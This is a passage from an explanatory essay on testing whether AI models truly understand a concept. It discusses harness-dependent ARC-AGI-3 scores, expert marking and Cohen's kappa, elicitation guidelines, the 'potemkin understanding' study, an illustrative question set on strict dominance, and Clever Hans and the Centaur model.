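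Filan's best evidence that Opus 4.6 knew the rules is that it got every accent right when he translated the passage into English and had the model translate it back. One entrant who had learned the correct answer also eventually got Opus 4.6 to reach it, by stressing how many tokens it could use and how strict the marker was. This is weaker evidence, because the entrant could already recognise a correct answer when it appeared.

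At least one reader objected that the challenge was unfair, since filling in a blank naturally means inserting a listed word unchanged. Filan replies that other exercises in the book require students to change the words to fit, and that Opus 4.6 was already changing some of the accents. The second reply is stronger, because a model that took the instructions literally would not have changed any accents. But Filan suspects that the model changed the accent on ἀλλά ("but") only because that word nearly always appears in running text with the changed accent. An instruction to adjust the accents would have made clear what the exercise required, but it would also have given away the one thing that entrants had to find out.

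Anthropic released Opus 4.7 just over a week after the challenge began. When Filan tried it on the exercise, it got the answer wrong, and he concluded that his challenge was still unsolved. He had not realised that adaptive thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length when it judges a task to be hard, was off. With the setting on, Opus 4.7 got the accents right at the first attempt. The entrants had known how to work with the model but couldn't mark its answers. Filan could mark them, but he had set the model up wrongly. He had also briefly declared the challenge solved because of correct entries from Opus 4.7, although the challenge was about Opus 4.6.

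It isn't clear why the newer model did better. Filan guessed that it was more capable in general, and that it might split Greek text into tokens in a way that made accents easier to handle. A commenter tested both models on a few dozen Greek words and phrases and found that they split them in essentially the same way, which counts against the second guess.

Researchers have tried to do without an expert by training a model on easy questions, in the hope that the benefit carries over to hard ones, or by training it with no human answers at all. Both methods have improved accuracy on many tasks. But in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test sets make such methods look better than they are. No method they tried did well on their harder test sets, so for now someone who knows the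 subject still has to read the answers.

### One model, two scores

The set-up can affect results far more than a forgotten setting on a homework exercise suggests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Scores depend on how few actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two *harnesses*. A harness is the software that passes each state of the game to the model and carries out the moves it chooses.

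The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. These preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarise the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

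| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize takes each score from a single run, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% may be due to chance. The gap between the columns is harder to attribute to chance, because it is at least 35 points in every row. Astra even scored higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

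OpenAI had explained the likely reason two months earlier, after an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra later showed an even larger difference.

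Both of Astra's figures are genuine, but they describe different systems. Each is what Chen and colleagues call an embedded system, meaning a trained model together with outside help. The 62.7% is for Astra with a bare interface and its own notes, and the 99.9% is for Astra with OpenAI's memory management. The second setup is closer to what customers use, because OpenAI has the same features switched on in ChatGPT. There is no figure for Astra alone, and there could hardly be one, because in a long game something has to decide what goes into the prompt at each move.

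The higher figure seems to be better evidence of whether Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The adapter contains no information about any game and only preserves what the model has already worked out. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly, and we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't work out the rules. The lower figure is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standardised approach on that ground. ARC Prize also holds that a future machine with general intelligence should manage without the extra features.

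Mixing the two figures is a mistake. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the official test without mentioning that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a set-up where it could write and run its own code. Astra wrote small programs for each game, including one to solve mazes and another to predict how patrols would move. The human players had no such tools, and ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

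### Testing M with experts

If the questions about strict dominance are tables of payoffs, a short computer program can mark M's answers by comparing the numbers. Experts are needed when the questions are stories, like the one about the baker, or when M has to explain its answer, because somebody must then judge whether an unexpected wording is right. The following procedure needs at least four game theorists and one person who knows M well. It draws on advice from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and in particular on *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen.

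Two of the game theorists write the questions, separately and without seeing any of M's replies. They work separately because two people working together are likely to share blind spots, and they don't see the replies because people who write questions while chatting to a model tend to drift towards whatever it has just got right or wrong. For each question, they also write marking guidance on what counts as correct, partly correct and incorrect. The guidance must not demand anything the question didn't ask for, so if full marks require two reasons, the question has to ask for two. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen usually put their questions through two or three rounds of trial answers and revision, and treat difficulty in marking as a sign that the guidance needs work.

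The person who knows M then chooses its prompt and settings, using practice questions that will not appear in the test. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends starting with a baseline and a pilot study, fixing glaring failures, and trying techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and external tools. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI institutes, also includes elicitation experiments in the process for outside evaluators. The settings stay fixed after the practice. M's replies vary, so it answers each test question several times, typically five in AISI's own work.

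The other two game theorists mark the answers separately. The organiser mixes in answers from students and doesn't tell the markers which are M's. A marker who thinks machines can't understand anything, or who is impressed by M's fluent style, then has less chance to let that affect the mark, although the style may still reveal which answers are M's.

Suppose that Clara and Omar each mark the same 100 answers from M as right or wrong, with these results:

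| | Omar: right | Omar: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clara: right** | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| **Clara: wrong** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 75 + 10 = 85 answers, which sounds good. But both of them mark most answers right, so they would often agree even if they paid no attention to what M wrote. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of answers on which the markers agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them marks an answer right. Clara does so 80% of the time and Omar 85%, so by chance they would both say "right" for 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of the answers, and both say "wrong" for 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. That makes pₑ = 0.71, and

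κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29 ≈ 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, so Clara and Omar are only about halfway between the two. They have trouble agreeing on which answers are wrong. Of the 25 answers that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only 10. If M had done worse, the same 85% agreement could have given a much higher kappa. For instance, if they had both accepted 45 answers, both rejected 40 and still disagreed on 15, chance agreement would have fallen to 0.50 and kappa would have risen to 0.70. Anyone who reports kappa should therefore report the table too.

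Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement in a similar way when there are more than two markers, or grades such as "partly correct". AISI uses it to compare an automatic marker, a language model that follows the experts' guidance, with human experts, and typically gets values between 0.75 and 0.90. When a new model is much stronger, AISI usually has experts mark 50 of that model's answers to each set of questions and repeats the check, because an automatic marker that marks weak answers accurately may not do the same for good ones.

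If all 15 disputed answers are right, M scores 90%, and if all are wrong, it scores 75%, so a claim that M is right at least 85% of the time depends on how the disputes are settled. A third game theorist should read both markers' reasons before deciding. Sometimes the question will be at fault. Suppose ten of the disputes concern the baker who earns the same either way when her rival stays shut. The question asked whether she has a "dominant strategy", and M said yes. Omar accepted this because game theorists also use "dominant" in a weaker sense, for an option that is never worse than the others and sometimes better. Clara rejected it because she was looking for strict dominance. The remedy is to add the word "strictly" and ask M again. Whatever the outcome, the published kappa should be the one from before the discussion, since people who have just talked over their differences will naturally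 agree.

### When the experts are wrong

Even perfect agreement would not show that Clara and Omar were right, since they may have learned the same mistake from the same textbook. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn that expert markers bring errors and biases, and that checking the markers often means reading their explanations by hand. The questions can be wrong as well. Filan first asked for faultless Attic, the standard dialect of classical Greek. Ten days later he had to relax the requirement, because somebody had pointed out that at least one word in the textbook's exercise wasn't Attic, so no answer could have met the original standard if it was taken literally.

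Well-known tests have had similar problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, issued a corrected version of its FrontierMath problems in 2026. Researchers have also disputed some of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many fields.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose 5 of 100 official answers are wrong. If a weak model loses 50 marks, at most 5 of those losses are due to the key, but if a strong model loses 6, as many as 5 could be. A description of what the strong model "still doesn't understand" could then be mostly a list of the experts' own mistakes. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95%, so a model that scored 100% must have reproduced the five mistakes, which would suggest that it had seen the key.

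When experts re-examine the answers that a strong model got wrong, they should also re-examine a sample of the answers they marked right, because correcting only the first group can only raise the model's score. Preferably, they should not know how each answer was originally marked.

### Too little help, or too much

METR (2024), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published guidelines for deciding when a model needs more elicitation. METR calls a failure *spurious* if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusing to answer, ignoring a simple format, assuming that a human will finish the job, or giving up with most of the token allowance unused. An attentive person who doesn't know the subject could usually spot such a failure, and it tends to recur in the same direction. Reasoning wrongly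 about a tricky technical concept is an example of a *real* failure. METR had not yet tried the guidelines in a full evaluation and describes them as informed guesses.

Low marks on easy questions also suggest that something is wrong with the set-up, as do large swings in the score on the same question, such as METR's example of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing a model may use changes its measured ability, so if M's score is still rising when it reaches that limit, the test has not found the highest score M can reach.

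METR's test for spurious failures would have missed the errors in Greek accents, because nobody who doesn't know Greek could see that anything was wrong. The problem was revealed when Opus 4.6 got the same accents right in translation. If M fails on stories but can turn each story into a table and then solve the table, that is a good reason to keep trying other prompts before concluding that M can't handle stories.

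A tutor can also give the model too much help. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out that anyone can get a score of 100% by putting the correct answers in the prompt, though the leak is usually less obvious. METR counts a sentence of general advice that would help with every task as fixing the set-up, but if the model needs a hint specific to one task, it counts the failure as real. "Check each step before you answer" is general advice, since it contains nothing about dominance. But "Compare Ann's payoffs one column at a time" gives M most of the concept, so if M then succeeds, the tutor shares the credit.

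Fresh questions will expose a prompt or harness that works only on material its designer had seen. Noqta, a website, reports an extreme case from ARC Prize's testing, in which Opus 4.6, using a harness built around particular public games, scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another.

An expert can also give away the answer without hinting, by deciding when to stop. Opus 4.6 would eventually correct its accents if Filan kept prodding, but he had to know when they were right. If an examiner asks "Are you sure?" after every wrong answer and moves on after every right one, M can reach a perfect score by changing its answer until the questions stop. The examiner should ask the same question after right answers too, and see whether M sticks to them. To check whether hints give away the answer, the examiner can give them to people who have never heard of strict dominance. If those people can then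 answer as well as M does, M's answers are no evidence that it understood the concept before it got the hints.

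## Choosing questions that test the concept

Even with good markers and the right settings, an examiner can ask M only a few of the endless possible questions about strict dominance. Teachers have the same problem, and they manage with short exams. A few well-chosen questions usually show whether a student has understood an idea, because students tend to misunderstand it in only a few ways. One student might overlook ties, for example, and another might just look for the biggest number. Each mistake keeps producing the same sort of wrong answer, so a teacher who knows about it can write a question to catch it.

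A test has *construct validity* to the extent that it measures what it is meant to measure. The bar exam may have more construct validity for law graduates than for GPT-4. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) set out a condition under which an exam for people is also valid for models, and looked for evidence that models violate it. They point out that researchers used to draw more modest conclusions from test scores. If a program classified X-rays well, people expected it to do well on similar X-rays, and nobody said it understood vision. But when a language model passes an exam, people often conclude that it understands the subject.

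### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues use the haiku, a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, to explain their argument. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, so one or two examples are enough to reveal the mistake. The formal version goes like this:

1. Let X be the set of all pieces of text that are relevant to the concept, such as possible haikus and possible definitions of a haiku.
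2. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function f that gives each text in X the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct.
3. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have. It contains f* and every human misunderstanding.
4. A *keystone* is a smallest set of texts S for which the following holds: if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*. In other words, a person who gets everything in S right must have the correct interpretation.
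5. Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models can have. A model has *potemkin understanding* if its interpretation f agrees with f* on the whole keystone but differs from f* somewhere else. Each text on which they differ is a *potemkin*. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.
6. Keystones are therefore a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models can misunderstand the concept in the same ways as people and in no others.

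To see how a keystone works, suppose that people misunderstand haikus in only three ways. The table shows whether someone with each interpretation would accept three poems with different syllable patterns as haikus.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 | 5-8-5 | 7-5-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | no |
| "The pattern is 5-8-5" | no | yes | no |
| "Any three lines will do" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Any three lines with 17 syllables in total" | yes | no | yes |

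The 5-7-5 and 7-5-5 poems together make a keystone, because only a person with the correct interpretation would accept the first and reject the second. Neither poem is enough alone, because two of the misunderstandings lead to the right answer on the 5-7-5 poem and one leads to the right answer on the 7-5-5 poem.

Suppose a model accepts any poem whose lines run short, long, short. It gets both keystone questions right, but it would also accept the 5-8-5 poem, which makes that poem a potemkin. Children might use the same rule, and if they did, F_h would have a fifth member and the two poems would no longer be a keystone even for people. Whether a set of questions is a keystone depends on which misunderstandings exist, and for most concepts nobody has listed them.

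The condition F_l = F_h is also stricter than it needs to be. An exam would still work if models had some misunderstandings that no person has, as long as each one led to at least one wrong answer on the exam. So finding that a model misunderstands a concept in an inhuman way discredits an exam only if the model passes it anyway.

An exam that fails in this way can still support a narrow claim about how well the model will do on similar questions. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions from the same source. The broad claim, that the model understands the concept, also covers uses of the concept that the exam leaves out, so a potemkin can refute it without affecting the narrow claim.

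### What the models got wrong

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts, 12 from literature, 9 from game theory and 11 from the psychology of bias. Strict dominance was one of them. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, on the grounds that we trust people who can clearly define a haiku to know what one is. They then gave seven models three ways to use each concept:

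- *Classifying*: saying whether an example is a true instance of the concept. In literature and game theory, each concept had five true examples and five false ones. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples.
- *Generating*: producing an instance that meets certain constraints, such as a game in which both players have a strictly dominant strategy.
- *Editing*: changing an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for example by completing a haiku with some words missing.

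The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The *potemkin rate* is how often a model answered the other tasks wrongly when it had defined the concept correctly. Guessing gets half the classification answers right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate for that task to give a model that always guessed a score of 1. The table gives their published classification rates, then the ordinary percentage of wrong answers on each task.

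| Model | Classification rate as published | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
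| Overall | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

(The conference proceedings print 0.44 as the overall classification rate. This must be a mistake, because the seven rates above it average about 0.55.)

Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no. GPT-4o also stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, but it failed to give a possible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have been correct.

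### How to read the rates

The error rate is doubled to account for lucky guesses, though critics have complained that this inflates the results. Suppose a model knows the answer to a proportion k of yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest. It will get half its guesses wrong, so its error rate is (1 − k)/2, and doubling this gives 1 − k, the proportion on which it guessed. A doubled rate of 0.55 would then mean that the models guessed on 55% of the questions. But if a model consistently applies a mistaken rule instead of guessing, the undoubled error rate of 28% is easier to interpret.

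Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rates in these results, so halving a published figure gives the ordinary error rate only for classification. The 40% for generating and the 40% for editing are already ordinary error rates. The doubling makes classification look like the hardest task, although it had the fewest wrong answers.

A more serious problem is that no people took the test. By definition, a potemkin is a failure that no person who passed the keystone would make, so it matters how people who can define these concepts would do. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples, not scores. They are surely right about "out" and "soft", but the psychological biases are less clear. The classification examples for those biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people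 ask whether they are overreacting. For each post, three psychologists voted on whether the writer showed a particular bias. Whenever the vote was two to one, the psychologist in the minority would have been marked wrong on that question.

A definition is also a doubtful keystone for people, since students often memorise definitions for exams and then can't use them. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that we might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before trusting that she understands it. They therefore simulated longer keystones, which required up to four correct classifications as well as the definition, and measured how often a model that had passed went on to answer ten more questions correctly. This rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with the definition and four classifications.

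They call that a modest gain, although the rate has more than doubled. Requiring ten correct answers is also a demanding standard. A model with an independent 85% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20% of the time. The low figures are therefore compatible with models that usually classify correctly, but they do suggest that a model's definition is weak evidence of how it will do on the rest.

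Even after these corrections, the models misclassified more than a quarter of the examples and got two fifths of the generating and editing tasks wrong, though they could define nearly all the concepts. People who could define the concepts that well would probably have done better, but someone would have to test them to be sure.

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are no guide to what current models get wrong. A limited search found no replication on 2026 models. The keystone argument does not depend on the rates and applies to any model whose possible misunderstandings nobody has mapped.

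### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might fail to apply a concept because it has a consistent but slightly wrong idea of it, like someone who thinks haikus have 5-8-5 syllables, or because it has no single idea of it. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce either an instance or a non-instance of a concept. In a separate conversation, they showed the model what it had produced and asked whether that was an instance. This test needs no expert labels and doesn't depend on how people would perform, so it is harder to dismiss than the main results.

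These scores are also doubled, so the average of 0.22 across nine models means that a model contradicted itself about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, or 32%, while o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, contradicted itself only about 1% of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherence as well as misunderstanding. This conclusion fits GPT-4o better than Gemini-2.0, which misclassified 27% of examples but contradicted itself only about 5% of the time. Gemini may have had consistent wrong ideas, or it may have produced examples that were easy to judge. Incoherence is also a problem for the formal argument, which assumes that a model has one interpretation f of each concept. If GPT-4o treats "soft" as a rhyme for "out" when it writes but not when it judges, no single function describes its interpretation of rhyme.

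Their other automatic test starts from multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a widely used collection covering many subjects. When a model answers one correctly, it has to write five more questions on the same concept, answer them, and mark its own answers in fresh conversations. The researchers also have it write and mark slightly wrong answers, in case it approves of everything. A potemkin is any case where the model marks an answer it meant to be right as wrong, or one it meant to be wrong as right.

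In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 made up a question about how two people at a family reunion were related. One person's father and the other person's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. The model correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

The average rate was 0.62 after doubling, so 31% of the marks were not as expected. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on how often models misunderstand. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and they count both as misunderstanding the concept. If it approves a wrong answer, the test misses the mistake. But the argument works only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. A model could also disagree with itself because its question was ambiguous or because it made an arithmetic mistake unrelated to the concept. It is also unclear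 why o3-mini had a rate of 0.66 here when it almost never contradicted itself about its own examples.

### Explaining without applying, and the reverse

In 2023, West and colleagues had already described a gap between different uses of a concept. In what they called the "generative AI paradox", models produced expert-quality work but made mistakes when answering questions about it. In the potemkin study, by contrast, the models were good at explaining and worse at producing.

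Other researchers have since found models that can state a concept but fail to use it. *CORE* (2025), which proposes a way of training models on mathematical concepts, reports that when models got an exercise wrong and then had to explain the concept behind it, they usually defined it correctly. This fits the potemkin results, but it covers only exercises the models had failed, so it doesn't show how often a model that can state a concept will fail to apply it.

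*KLEAR* (2026) offers a better comparison. It uses matched sets of Korean-language questions that require the same knowledge at three levels of application, A1 to A3. None of the eight models did better at A3 than at A2. When given the necessary knowledge, all but one model scored at least 83.3% at A2, but scores at A3 ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge then raised every model's A3 score by 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points, so missing facts cannot explain all the errors.

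The gap between recognising a state of mind and applying that knowledge varies a great deal from task to task. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three fairly small models on stories about what people know and believe. In one set of stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised a character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%, and Llama's lower score shows that it was systematically choosing the wrong answer. Reminding it of the character's state of mind raised its score to 63.2%. In another set of stories the gap was small or absent, and in a third, one model did better on the applied questions than on the recognition questions.

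Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that separate mechanisms in a language model may support explaining a concept and applying it, which would make one ability weaker evidence of the other than it is in people. They also think "illusion of understanding" wrongly describes GPT-4o's rhyming. GPT-4o explained the scheme and recognised that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme, so in their view it had some real understanding, even though this did not control what it wrote. Mancoridis and colleagues would reply that a person with that much understanding would have found a rhyme. Both sides can agree that GPT-4o's explanation was correct but was a poor guide to its poem.

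### A question set for strict dominance

In M's case, a correct definition should therefore count for little, and the examiner should test several uses of the concept separately. Each question should also catch a particular misunderstanding. The following table gives only Ann's payoffs, because Ben's don't affect whether she has a strictly dominant strategy.

| | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Right |
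|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Top** | 9 | 0 |
| **Ann plays Middle** | 8 | 3 |
| **Ann plays Bottom** | 5 | 5 |

Ann has no strictly dominant strategy here, since Top is best for her if Ben plays Left and Bottom is best if he plays Right. But three mistaken rules would each select a different strategy. If M uses the largest single payoff, it will choose Top, which contains the 9. If it uses the highest total, it will choose Middle, whose payoffs add up to 11, compared with 9 for Top and 10 for Bottom. If it uses the best worst case, it will choose Bottom, where Ann always gets at least 5. A wrong answer therefore suggests which rule M is following.

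Tables that do contain a strictly dominant strategy can't show whether M is using one of these rules. All three rules give the right answer on such tables, because an option that pays more in every column also has the largest single payoff, the highest total and the best worst case. A test that used only such tables would have poor construct validity, even if M had never seen any of them before.

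The examiner also can't use only tables without a strictly dominant strategy, because M could then get full marks by always saying no. The set below includes both kinds. In it, "the table" means the one above.

| Task | Question | Correct answer | Misunderstanding that a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | What is a strictly dominant strategy? | An option that gives a player a better result than any other, whatever the other players do | "Dominant" means winning, or beating the opponent |
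| Classify | Does Ann have a strictly dominant strategy in the table? | No | The largest payoff, highest total or best worst case is enough |
| Classify | Top pays Ann 7 against Left and 3 against Right. Bottom pays her 6 and 2. Is Top strictly dominant? | Yes | Every payoff from Top must beat every payoff from Bottom, so 3 against 6 rules it out |
| Construct | Write a two-by-two game in which Ben has a strictly dominant strategy and Ann has none. | Many are possible | One should compare Ben's payoffs down a column instead of across a row, or use Ann's payoffs to judge Ben's options |
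| Edit | Change one payoff in the table so that Ann has a strictly dominant strategy. | Raise Top against Right above 5, or Bottom against Left above 9 | Beating one other option is enough |
| What if | Ben plays Left nine times out of ten. Does Ann now have a strictly dominant strategy in the table? | No | A strictly dominant strategy is the best bet, given what the other player will probably do |
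| Reject a near miss | Top pays Ann 4 against Left and 3 against Right. Bottom pays her 4 and 1. Is Top strictly dominant? | No, only weakly dominant | Ties don't matter |

The editing question shows why a wrong answer can be worth reading closely. If M raises the payoff for Top against Right from 0 to 4, Top beats Middle in both columns but still loses to Bottom when Ben plays Right. M would have compared the right numbers, but not for every option. A two-row table couldn't reveal this mistake, because Top would have only one other option to beat.

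A near miss can also be a definition with a subtle error. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a test in which models had to spot definitions that researchers had falsified. Every model missed the same 69 false definitions. The two models that reason before answering both accepted another 78 that at least one of the other models rejected. One false definition described a standby component that takes over after a failure, but omitted that the failure must be in a primary element. A reasoning model filled in the missing condition from its background knowledge and accepted the definition. In other cases, a model noticed the error while reasoning and accepted the definition anyway.

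The examiner could give M these three altered definitions, mixed with correct ones in unfamiliar wording, and ask whether each is complete and correct:

- "An option that gives a player at least as good a result as any other, whatever the other players do." This allows ties.
- "An option that gives a player a better result than any other, given what the other players have chosen." This describes the best reply to one particular choice by the others.
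- "An option that gives a player a better result than any other." This leaves out the most important part, and M may supply it without noticing.

A person who has only memorised the definition may accept the first two because they look like it. If M recites the definition perfectly but also accepts them, its recitation was weak evidence even that it knows what the words mean.

The broad claim also covers cases in ordinary language, so each table needs a matching story. Suppose the baker would earn £900 more by opening on Sundays if the rival across the street stayed shut, but £50 less if the rival opened too. Opening isn't strictly dominant, because she does worse by opening if the rival opens, but many people would call it dominant in the loose sense that it looks like a good plan. If M gets the table right and the story wrong, it may be taking "dominant" in its everyday sense. The examiner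 can check by giving the definition and asking again.

After M constructs its own game, the examiner should show it to M in a fresh conversation and ask which players have a strictly dominant strategy. This repeats the incoherence test of Mancoridis and colleagues, but here a short program can check both answers. If the answers conflict, the examiner can therefore tell whether M made its mistake in writing the game or in judging it.

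The examiner should also give the questions to students who have just learned the definition. Their scores would supply the human comparison that the potemkin study lacked. Their mistakes would show whether the last column of the table lists misunderstandings that people actually have, or only those the examiner thought of. If M defines the concept correctly but fails a question that almost all students with a correct definition get right, that failure is a potemkin in a sense close to the original.

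M's results should stay separate for each task. Llama was nearly perfect at one kind of question in Saxena and colleagues' first set of stories and worse than a coin flip at the rest, but its average of 51.5% over all the questions would suggest that it half understands people. Any correction for guessing should also vary by task. A guesser has a one in two chance of being right on a yes-or-no question but only one in four when choosing between Top, Middle, Bottom and "none", so doubling the error rate would overcorrect on the four-option task.

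If M passes everything, the examiner can rule out the misunderstandings in the last column, but M may still have one that no student has ever had. It might, for instance, compare payoffs correctly only when they are whole numbers below ten, or only when the table lists Ann's options in rows. A payoff of 412.5 wouldn't confuse a person who understood strict dominance, so a teacher wouldn't think to test it, but the examiner has to include such payoffs to find out whether M handles them correctly.

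## Ruling out memory and shortcuts

A model can answer even good questions correctly without understanding the concept. M may have read the questions and their answers during training, or something in how the examiner writes questions may give the answers away. Correct answers support the claim that M understands strict dominance only if M would have answered wrongly under the most likely other explanations.

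### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired Berlin schoolteacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans was usually right, even when von Osten wasn't there and someone else asked the questions. In 1904 a committee that included a zoo director and a circus manager looked for trickery and found none. Von Osten believed he had taught the horse to count.

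The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his results in 1907, had people ask Hans questions without knowing the answers, for example by holding up a card without looking at the number on it. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong otherwise. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst eventually found that questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads a little when Hans reached the right number. By making the same movements on purpose, Pfungst could start and stop the tapping without asking anything.

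Pfungst thought of a cue that could produce right answers without any arithmetic, removed it, and checked whether Hans still answered correctly. He then supplied the cue without the question, which confirmed that the cue was enough. Removing a cue is only a fair test if the task is still possible without it. Hans could still hear the question when he couldn't see the questioner, so a horse that could add would still have got it right. If Pfungst had blocked Hans's ears as well, Hans would have failed whether or not he could add.

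### Centaur

Researchers have recently used the same method on Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025). They took Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which over 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. Each transcript contains the instructions for an experiment and records what one participant saw, which keys they pressed and what happened next. In one experiment, participants repeatedly choose between two slot machines. Centaur has to predict the participant's next choice, whether or not it is a good one.

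Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Its score for each choice is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the participant chose. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options scores −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Centaur's average score was 0.44, which corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of about 0.64, compared with about 0.57 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. Centaur beat those models in all but one case.

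The new and old participants had done the same experiments, so any quirk of those experiments would have helped Centaur with both groups. Binz and colleagues therefore also tested it on experiments that differed from its training data. The scores below can be compared only within a row, because the experiments offer different choices.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
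|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Same task, with flying carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options where similar experiments had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of the training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

These results are about predicting people. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether Centaur understands the instructions it reads. They chose the four tasks on which it had predicted people best. In one, participants see a series of trees with different amounts of leaves and branches, accept or reject each tree for a garden, and learn how many points it was worth. Liu and Ding altered the text in three ways:

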